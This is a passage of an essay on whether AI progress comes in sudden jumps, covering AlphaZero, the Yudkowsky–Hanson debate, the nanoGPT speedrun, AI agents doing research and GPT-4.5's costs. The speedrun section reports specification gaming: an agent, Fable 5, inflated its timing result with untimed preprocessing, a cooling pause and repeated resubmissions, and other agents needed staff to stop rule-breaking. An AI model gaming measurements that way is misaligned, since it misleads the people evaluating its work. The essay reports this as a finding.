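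The departure was smaller in chess. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 percent against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Chess programs gained roughly 50 points a year for much of their history, and at that rate the lead equals about two years of progress. The estimate is rough, partly because draws between strong players compress the scale, and partly because the match fixed the time for each move and gave Stockfish only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions.

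The jump was much larger when measured only against earlier chess programs that learned how to judge positions. Researchers had been building such programs since the 1990s, but none had overtaken the best handcrafted ones. NeuroChess won only 13 percent of its games against an ordinary chess program. Twenty years later Giraffe, a master's project by Matthew Lai, reached the level of an international master. Lai then joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, which beat the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

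Generality is another possible measure. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. But few people had been trying to build a single method for chess, shogi and Go. A jump on a measure that few people are working to improve is little evidence of what happens when many companies are competing.

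### KataGo and the falling cost of the same result

In February 2019, sixteen months after the AlphaGo Zero announcement, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street published KataGo, a program that learned Go by the same basic method with a small fraction of the computation. Wu trained it for 19 days on at most 28 graphics chips, about 1.4 chip-years in total (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). KataGo then won about 60 percent of its games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo's training had used about 74 chip-years. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 chip-years, though on a different type of chip, and KataGo never played AlphaZero.

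Most of the savings came from several modest changes. AlphaZero learned only who had won each game, which is very little information from a couple of hundred moves. KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so if it lost because it misjudged one corner, training corrected its judgement of that corner. Wu's two-day test runs suggest that training without this idea and a related one about the final score would take 1.65 times as long. KataGo also searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it finished more games with the same computing power, which made training 1.37 times as efficient. Four other groups of changes each made training between 1.25 and 1.6 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the six gains make it about nine times as efficient.

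This is ordinary rapid trial and error, with no single change responsible for the result. Wu's tests also show that short experiments can undervalue an improvement. Three of the improvements had little effect early in training and helped much more later, so an even shorter test might have led Wu to discard them. Wu suspects that the two-day runs underestimate their value for the same reason. The combined factor of nine is well below the fiftyfold saving over ELF, and Wu attributes some of the difference to engineering.

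The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best way to use computing power in Go, where finishing more long games is valuable, may not suit chess. Developers also used KataGo's efficiency to train even stronger networks, not only to save money. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), these later networks trained for over 15,000 chip-days, nearly 30 times as many as the one that beat ELF. Even so, the paper reports that opponents trained to exploit KataGo's blind spots could beat it, so a program can be far better than people at a game and still have weaknesses that ordinary matches don't reveal.

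### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what Go showed

Hanson argued in 2008 that broad ability comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, which many companies build up over time, so no single laboratory should get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of a thinking system, mattered more. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. ("Foom" is the debate's nickname for a sudden, runaway gain in AI capability.) People had spent centuries working out how to play Go, and AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge and played better. It also had a simpler design than its predecessors and didn't need parts from a market of specialised suppliers.

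Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional in an even game to playing far better than any human. His argument for fast progress had relied mostly on AI improving itself, which had not happened here. He had even lost money betting against such rapid gains.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. But people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson expected a system as broadly capable as the world economy to need a great many. Their debate was about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across most tasks, and success at a board game was little evidence either way. Hanson thought AI progress had been slow when averaged over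 all tasks, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

The evidence from Go supports Yudkowsky's claim about design more strongly than his claim about the advantage of a single laboratory. Volunteers released Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, within days of the announcement, though training it took far longer. Facebook's version and KataGo followed. DeepMind was ahead for a while, but others could copy its method once it was published. A company that kept its method secret might hold its lead longer.

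Language models have since weakened Hanson's reply about breadth. By 2026, a single model trained with a fairly simple recipe could write software, solve advanced maths problems and answer questions about law or biology. Hanson's estimate of centuries looks far too long. But language models acquired that breadth by training on vast amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered essential and AlphaGo Zero did without. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, started from a network already trained on human text.

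### Humans and chimpanzees

Go is a narrow task, so Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump in general ability comes from evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are closely related and have similarly built brains, yet only humans have writing, mathematics and spacecraft. In 2008 Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him comparing it to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". AI might likewise improve for years without much effect until someone adds the missing part.

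Brain size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. As Alexander relates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second produced one that came to dominate the planet. Perhaps large increases in the size of AI models will usually bring modest gains but, on one occasion, enormous ones.

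Alexander also tries scaling the time human evolution took to the history of AI. The human line developed over about seven million years after splitting from that of the chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. Alexander rightly calls this comparison forced, since the two histories need not run at proportional speeds.

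Christiano's main reply is that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and inventing better tools made little difference to either. A modest change could have made them much better at technology, but evolution would not have favoured it until such skills helped them survive and reproduce. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales shoot up when it finally does. AI developers, however, already want their systems to be useful. If an easy change would make a model ten times more useful, they will probably find it early, when the model is still weak.

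Yudkowsky answers that this leaves out how human ability spread from one task to another. Evolution shaped human brains for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains could later design nuclear power stations without evolution adding a separate ability for each step. He concludes that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers might come across something similar.

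That answer shows that such a change is possible, but not that AI will first go through the equivalent of a long chimpanzee stage. Christiano's reply also has a gap, because developers can only aim at what they can measure. In pre-training they reward a model for predicting text, and abilities such as writing code arise largely as by-products, much as mathematics did in humans. Unlike evolution, though, developers can see those by-products in each new model and build on them.

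It is also unclear what made humans so successful. Hanson suggested a one-time gain from being able to pass knowledge on. A person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't invent mathematics, however good their brain. If language and culture explain most of humans' success, the threshold was in how well people could share what they learned. In that case, AI may not have a similar threshold ahead, since language models already start with much of what people have written down.

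Christiano also argues that, in general, a slightly worse but nearly as useful version comes first. Yudkowsky objects that a predecessor can contain most of the right ideas and still achieve almost nothing. Alexander gives two of Yudkowsky's examples: no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and there was no aeroplane that almost flew for the Wright brothers to enlarge. In Go, both views have some support. The first AlphaGo was far ahead of earlier programs, as Yudkowsky would expect, but AlphaGo Zero had a very strong predecessor in Master.

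### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts collected the reasons people give for expecting a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The researchers note that large discontinuities are rare in technology and ask whether anything about AI should make one more likely. They found none of the arguments convincing, but they consider the question open.

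One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which researchers might discover in one step and so gain a lot of capability at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused a large jump, so someone would need to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. AlphaZero is a partial example, because its method fits in a few equations and it beat a program built on decades of chess engineering. But chess programs might have gained as much as its margin over that program, Stockfish, in a couple of years anyway.

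Another argument is that a company can copy a finished AI system almost for free, so the first AGI could quickly become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer in a day, but it replaces a slightly worse audio player, so little changes. The reply works only if a slightly worse AGI is already in use, which is the point in dispute. AI Impacts accepts that copying could amplify a jump caused by something else.

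People also argue from brain size that adding computing power might suddenly bring outsized gains. The researchers have a stronger answer to this argument. If adding computing power were such a cheap way to get a much better system, developers would already have done it, and they would be using huge amounts of computing power by the time AI reached any given level of ability. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for example because someone had found a new algorithm that made much better use of existing chips.

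AI Impacts had heard people call AlphaZero a discontinuity but hadn't checked. Its researchers would raise their estimate of the chance of a discontinuity for AGI if recent AI progress contained a large jump on a measure that people had already been working hard to improve. People were arguably working hard on Go before 2015, depending on how much effort the few small teams involved were making.

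### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea of a decisive run with a story, which they don't offer as a forecast. A fictional company called Galvanic has trained a new model, Sable, that differs from the models of the time in three ways. It has a long-term memory similar to a person's. It does most of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words, so its developers can't simply read its thoughts. It also performs better the more chips it runs on in parallel. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it overnight on about 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous maths problems.

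The long run matters because Galvanic has tested Sable only in much shorter runs on far fewer chips. Sable can now think for much longer and build on earlier thinking stored in its memory, so it can work out things it never reached in testing. By morning, the company has a much more capable system than the one it evaluated.

Several reviewers objected to the sudden jump in capability. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on the jump without properly defending it. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint, and expected more gradual progress that would let researchers learn from weaker systems first. The story is also open to AI Impacts' point about computing power. If Sable improves with every extra chip, Galvanic could have run it on 2,000 chips and then 20,000, and plotted the results. A smooth curve would have given the company some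 warning. The jump happens only if Galvanic skips those steps or Sable crosses a threshold that smaller runs don't reveal, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with the nuclear pile.

Some of the story's premises have proved true of real models. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, so a finished model's ability depends on how much computing power its user devotes to it. One general recipe has also succeeded at many kinds of task, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a broadly capable system needn't be an assembly of specialised parts.

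The premise that a model can arrive without useful predecessors has held up less well. Time horizons grew from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for GPT-5, with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between, and people used and studied all of them. Christiano expected this pattern, although gradual improvement so far can't rule out a threshold later.

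## The nanoGPT speedrun: cheap trial and error by people and by AI agents

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, and has to reach the same error on the same sample of web text. Contestants can change almost anything else. They publish the code behind every record, so the next contestant starts from the best recipe so far. The contest is much closer than Go to what AI companies do, though on a tiny scale, since the starting model had 124 million parameters.

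The contest measures error by the probability the model gives to each word before seeing it. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the *i*-th word of a test text, the error, or loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The target is 3.28, which means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 27. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

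According to modded-nanogpt, the contest's code repository, the starting recipe of May 2024 took 45 minutes. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was paying about $24 an hour for this type of machine (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that price, the original run costs $18. The fastest recipe of October 2026 takes 6.7 seconds and costs less than five cents.

### From 45 minutes to under seven seconds

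*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. The list and the starting time show that the speed of progress varied widely.

| | Improvements | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 16 | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 15% |
| From January 2025 | 74 | 214 to 67.6 seconds | 1.6% |
| Second-latest record | 1 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 41% |
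| Latest record, October 2026 | 1 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 83% |

The 92 improvements each cut the training time by about 6 percent on average, but few were close to that figure. If every halving of the time counts equally, the first 16 improvements account for about 42 percent of the progress, the next 74 for 19 percent, and the last two for 39 percent.

Most of the early gains came from ideas that researchers elsewhere already knew. The first 77 records made training 31 times faster, and METR (2026) classified them by where each idea came from. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas a further 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest a further 1.6 times. One early record saved 30 percent just by adopting a newly released library for attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another.

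The contest's best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The adjustment to one layer of the network is a grid of numbers, and it tends to push hard in a few directions and barely at all in others. Muon scales the grid down and then evens out these strengths by repeatedly replacing each strength *s* with

$$a s + b s^3 + c s^5$$

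One branch of the contest uses the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which raise a strength of 0.5 to 0.83 after one step and to 1.00 after two. The model then learns from weak directions as well as strong ones.

After the first few months, contestants found much smaller savings. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by sixteen changes made in 2025. The two best saved about four seconds each, and all sixteen together saved about 28 seconds. About a third of that came from engineering, such as fetching the next batch of text while the chips were working on the previous one. When METR used the contest to test AI agents in July 2026, it counted this steady progress as an advantage. No record in the previous year and a half had cut the time by more than 8 percent.

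By the end of October, the last two records in the table had broken that pattern. The first of them was a jump partly because it combined at least six changes. If the contestants had submitted the changes one at a time, the graph would show several smaller steps.

Brunborg's own record came mainly from giving the model hints about the next word. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the AI chips trained the model, to build a table of which words follow each short sequence of words in a large body of training text. The hints are the most common continuations in the table, and the model learns how much weight to give them. They help a great deal with passages that occur only a few times, such as a line from *The Merchant of Venice*. In several such passages, a model without hints typically gave the correct next word a probability of 1 to 3 percent,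 while the model with hints gave it 83 to 97 percent. Most of the total gain, however, came from stock phrases and everyday text.

Going from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 would have taken about 27 months at the pace of January 2025 to April 2026, or about a year at the average pace since May 2024, which includes the easy early gains. The previous record was at most about six months old, so this was a discontinuity by either measure.

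So very cheap, very fast testing produced 74 small improvements and then a large one. The large one had forerunners, as Christiano would expect. An earlier record had saved 5 percent by storing a set of numbers for each pair of neighbouring words, and the 39.9-second recipe used a much bigger table, with 84.6 million rows. But nobody could have predicted the 83 percent saving by extending a trend line from the 5 percent one. The idle processors had been there since the contest began, but it took more than two years for someone to use them this way.

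### What an improvement costs people

The runs are cheap, but finding improvements takes many hours of work. For its study of AI agents, METR (2026) interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them. They estimated that six of those records had taken 142 hours of work and cut the training time by 9.8 percent in total. Using these figures and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

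Each of the two had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contestant tried around thirty ideas over about three days at Christmas, and the one that worked saved 3.1 percent.

It would be natural for each further percent to cost more than the last, as the easy ideas run out. A standard way to write this is

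$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where *A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort and the left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency grows. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next 1 percent. If β is 0, the effort stays the same. METR found that a 1 percent saving cost about as much work when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes, so β was close to 0.

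That is a surprisingly good return, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The estimates of working time are also rough. They leave out the research behind ideas that contestants took from papers, and about 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent thinking about the contest and discussing it with others.

### AI agents run the loop

A program can time each run and check its error, so an AI agent can carry out the whole cycle of trial and error alone.

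METR let six AI models try to speed up training, starting from a recipe that took about 86 seconds. Each had up to five days and $10,000, with access to 32 H100 chips. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster, roughly the gain from one or two human records.

METR expresses such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people only on budgets below it. The highest horizon was $3,300. Most of the money went to experiments. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of the recipe, largely different settings of the same few quantities. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the best two models' ideas but called the ideas "mostly fiddling with knobs".

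More experiments did produce a record in another branch of the contest, which allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings and counts training steps instead of seconds. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents' work on this branch over two weeks in the spring. They made about 10,000 runs, averaging about ten minutes each on an eight-chip machine. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, 2 percent below the human record of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. Both relied heavily on methods that people were publishing at the time. When the company told them to test only new ideas, they found no improvement. They also weren't fully independent, since staff stepped in about a hundred times, often just to check on them but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

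Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested AI agents without human help. The company tested 18 models in 153 runs of up to eight days each, with no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry had by then reached 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) that it couldn't choose. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

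| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

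The exact ranking is uncertain. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, and two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point could therefore be due to chance. But the gap between the strongest and weakest models is far too large to be chance, and those models were released within months of each other.

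None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents found versions of techniques already in the research literature, and most of the agents found the same ones. GPT-5.5 needed 284 more steps without the human submissions, which suggests how much they had helped in the spring, although it also had much less time.

Agents can also improve a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure, which is called specification gaming. This happened in a similar contest to train a network as quickly as possible to recognise small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with 94 percent accuracy. The best existing recipe took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Researchers gave three models five attempts each, and only Fable 5 improved on that recipe. Its best attempt appeared to cut the time by 22 percent, but an audit found that the real improvement was 7.6 percent, to 1.83 seconds.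 That improvement came from training on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later, a trick already known from other image contests.

Much of the rest came from doing work while the clock wasn't running. Fable 5 prepared the training pictures before the timed section began, and it added a 60-second pause so that the chip could cool down and run faster. In other attempts it submitted the same recipe repeatedly to try to get a faster machine. A person had to read the code to find these tricks, so the quick automatic test had to be supplemented with a slower manual check. Prime Intellect had tightened its rules after seeing similar behaviour in earlier runs, and its hourly checks in the August study found no cheating.

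### Better experiments in place of more experiments

Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal numbers of experiments. They learned more from each one. Much of the difference came down to handling noise. If identical recipes give losses that vary by a typical amount *s*, and a change lowers the loss by δ, then the number of runs needed to detect the change is proportional to

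$$\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. In 42 of the runs, the agents discovered that results vary much less with a fixed seed. They could then compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements for the same money.

Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models reran tests that gave borderline results. They also retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, since an idea that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

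Thinking can sometimes replace a training run, but only up to a point. Kimi K3 used a small numerical simulation to look for better coefficients for Muon's formula. The standard coefficients left the strengths scattered between 0.68 and 1.13, and the new ones brought them all within 0.1 percent of 1. In real training, the new coefficients did slightly worse. The simulation made it unnecessary to try hundreds of coefficients on expensive chips, but it could not show that perfectly even strengths were the wrong goal.

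*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measures skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at running them. An AI model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions from the results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from its experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This comparison is demanding because the best of several attempts is usually much better than a typical expert's.

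If the advantage carried over to a company's real research, the company could get as much done with its existing chips as those experts could with 2.3 times as many. That would partly make up for a shortage of chips. The result doesn't show how easily better judgement could keep replacing compute as experiments became scarcer, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Judgement can't replace compute entirely, because even a researcher with perfect judgement needs some runs to learn from.

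### Whether small-scale gains survive at large scale

AI companies work on models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's, and a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. Some of the speedrun's ideas have carried over to larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were later trained with Muon. Karpathy also put many of the speedrun's improvements into nanochat, a project for training a small chatbot cheaply. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long it takes to outperform the full-sized GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, and by January 2026 Karpathy could beat the result for about $73, partly because computing had become cheaper.

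Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiments tested the transfer more directly. An AI agent edits a small training script, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the error falls, and repeats. In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent to do this for about two days on a network with 12 layers. It found around twenty improvements that also worked on a network with 24 layers. Together they cut nanochat's time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But doubling the number of layers is a small increase compared with scaling up to a frontier model. On the small task, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* has since reported an automated system that reached the previous best error 1.3 times as fast.

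Brunborg's hints may transfer less well to large models than Muon does. They supply facts and phrases that a small model hasn't had time to memorise, but a large model trained for months has already memorised far more of them.

Some methods have the opposite property and look unimpressive until the model is large. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of

$$G(C) = g\,C^{\gamma}$$

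where *C* is the size of the training run. If γ is 0, the method saves the same proportion at every size, and a cheap test measures it correctly. If γ is 0.2, a run a million times larger gets about 16 times the benefit, and the cheap test badly undervalues the method.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, argue that most past progress came from methods whose benefit grows in this way. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they trained small models with individual innovations removed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they took from the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, so they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

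Gundlach and colleagues then trained two network designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to frontier-sized runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

This seems to conflict with a contest in which small models train 400 times faster after two and a half years. The difference is partly because the speedrun measures seconds on a fixed machine, so contestants also gain by making the chips do more calculations per second, while Gundlach's paper counts only the calculations. METR points to two estimates of progress since 2019 in training a model like GPT-2. One is that training became about 700 times faster, and the other is that its cost fell by a factor of about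 75. Yet both imply that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7 a year.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reports results that are more encouraging for small experiments. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, the hardware used in the speedrun, and about half under a limit on total compute equal to that of GPT-2's training run. However, among innovations that used substantial resources, compute requirements doubled every year.

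The two papers differ because Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by how much they helped. Half of the innovations could have come from small machines and still have contributed little of the total gain. The papers also measure different stages of the work. Researchers at Google trained the first transformers in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips, so a small experiment was enough to invent the design, but getting most of the benefit took much larger runs.

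Barnett's count suggests that if a company could no longer add chips, its researchers or AI agents would keep finding useful ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that those ideas might produce much slower progress than before, because much of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only as training runs grew.

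## GPT-4.5: what experiments cost at the frontier, and a very large run that gave a modest gain

Contestants in the speedrun could test an idea for a few dollars. An AI company also has to find out whether the idea still works in a model thousands of times larger, and it can train only a few models of that size a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is one of the few very large models whose preparation, cost and disappointing results are at least partly public.

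### How a company prepares a large run

Developers usually try an idea first on the smallest model that gives a reliable result. If it works, they repeat the test on larger models and use a scaling law to forecast the result at full size. Suppose a change saves 20 percent of the compute in a small run, 10 percent in a run ten times larger, and 5 percent in one ten times larger again. It will probably save almost nothing in the final run, so the developers leave it out.

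"De-risking runs", near the top of the ladder, are large rehearsals that test the whole recipe at once, along with the chips and software for the final run.

AI companies rarely publish details of their experiments, but Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives them for Tülu 3, an open project at the research institute Ai2. Its developers started from pre-trained models and did only the later stages of training, known as post-training, which were much cheaper. The table also includes a speedrun test and GPT-4.5's final run, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the run's size and length. All costs assume $2 per chip per hour.

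| Run | Chips | Length | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun test | 8 | 10 minutes | $3 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 8 or 32 | under a day | up to $1,500 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 32 or 64 | 2–3 days | $3,000–$9,000 |
| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | 256 | several days | $12,000 a day |
| GPT-4.5, final run | 40,000–100,000 | 90–165 days | $170 million–$790 million |

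At least 80 percent of the Tülu 3 experiments used the smallest model, and about 19 percent used the middle one. But the experiments on the middle model probably used more chip time in total, because each took several times as much. According to Interconnects, compute is the bottleneck on projects like Tülu 3, whereas one of the speedrun's record holders had said that the bottleneck was ideas.

OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4.5 took much longer. Members of the team described them in a podcast, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises. The team began work about a year before the run, knowing that a large new cluster of chips was coming. They tested planned changes at different sizes to check that the benefits would hold at larger ones. They also did what one member called "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the same podcast. The project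 eventually took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

The rehearsals didn't reveal every problem. No single cluster was big enough, so the team spread the run over several, and the new hardware failed often in the early weeks. At one point the projected finish was two years away. The program also crashed occasionally, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the fewest votes went to the actual one, a bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Fixing it solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. Some changes the team made during the run also helped more than expected, so trial and error continued even in the final run.

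### Betting on many changes at once

Some developers skip part of the ladder. In a "yolo run" (from "you only live once"), they change many things at once and bet that the combination will work.

One reason to do this is that ten possible changes have 1,024 combinations, far too many to test at any serious size. Testing the changes one by one would miss those that help only in combination, like the pairs Claude Fable 5 found in the speedrun. Such testing also takes time, and a company that isn't ready for one of its few big pre-training runs may have to wait months for the next.

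But the odds of success fall with every untested change. If each of ten changes has a 90 percent chance of working at full size, the chance that all ten work is only 35 percent. If the result is poor, the developers can't tell which change to blame without going back to the small experiments they skipped.

Interconnects calls managing yolo runs well a coveted skill, but considers it a failure when leaders impose a technical decision that experiments don't support. Such decisions sometimes work anyway, because so many techniques do, but they set a bad precedent. The newsletter also advises teams to expect failed runs and not to overreact during a run. The GPT-4.5 team found that when something looked very bad during training, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

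Even a carefully prepared run is partly a bet if it is the largest yet, because nobody has tried that recipe at that size.

### Where the money goes

Most of the compute that AI companies buy for research and development doesn't go into the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
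|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents that the company showed investors. To estimate the cost of most final runs, Denain and Wu started from the number of calculations each model needed and used

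$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{peak speed of a chip} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price of chip time}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ calculations on chips that can do about 10¹⁵ a second takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assumed between 15 and 35 percent for pre-training. With everything else equal, a run costs more than twice as much at 15 percent as at 35 percent.

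The main weakness of the comparison is that it measures spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs crash, researchers stop to fix bugs, and chips sit idle between tests. If OpenAI's other work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18 percent of the computation, compared with 9.6 percent of the spending. Spending is still the better measure of whether experimentation is cheap, since the company pays for idle chips too.

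The OpenAI total is also uncertain. Reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a research cost of $2 billion and a total of $5 billion. Four years would raise the total to $7 billion and lower the share spent on final runs to about 7 percent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. With any of these corrections, final runs are still less than half of the spending.

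The other 90 percent of OpenAI's spending includes trial and error, but also generating artificial training data, basic research, and training models the company never released. If OpenAI abandoned the result of a huge run, the cost would be in this category, so some of what looks like spending on experiments may have gone to failed final runs.

Even so, experiments account for most of the spending, although a single one can cost very little. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs in 2024. Spending has grown since. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Both the $50 billion and the $5.6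 billion include the cost of running models for customers.

The division of spending also affects how long a company could stay ahead after a jump. Much of the money spent on a new model goes to finding out what works, so a competitor that learned the method could repeat the result for a fraction of the price. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

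### What OpenAI expected and what it got

In April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students at Stanford that the company could say with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be much smarter than GPT-4. OpenAI was then preparing a model known internally as Orion. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees as saying that Orion was originally meant to be GPT-5.

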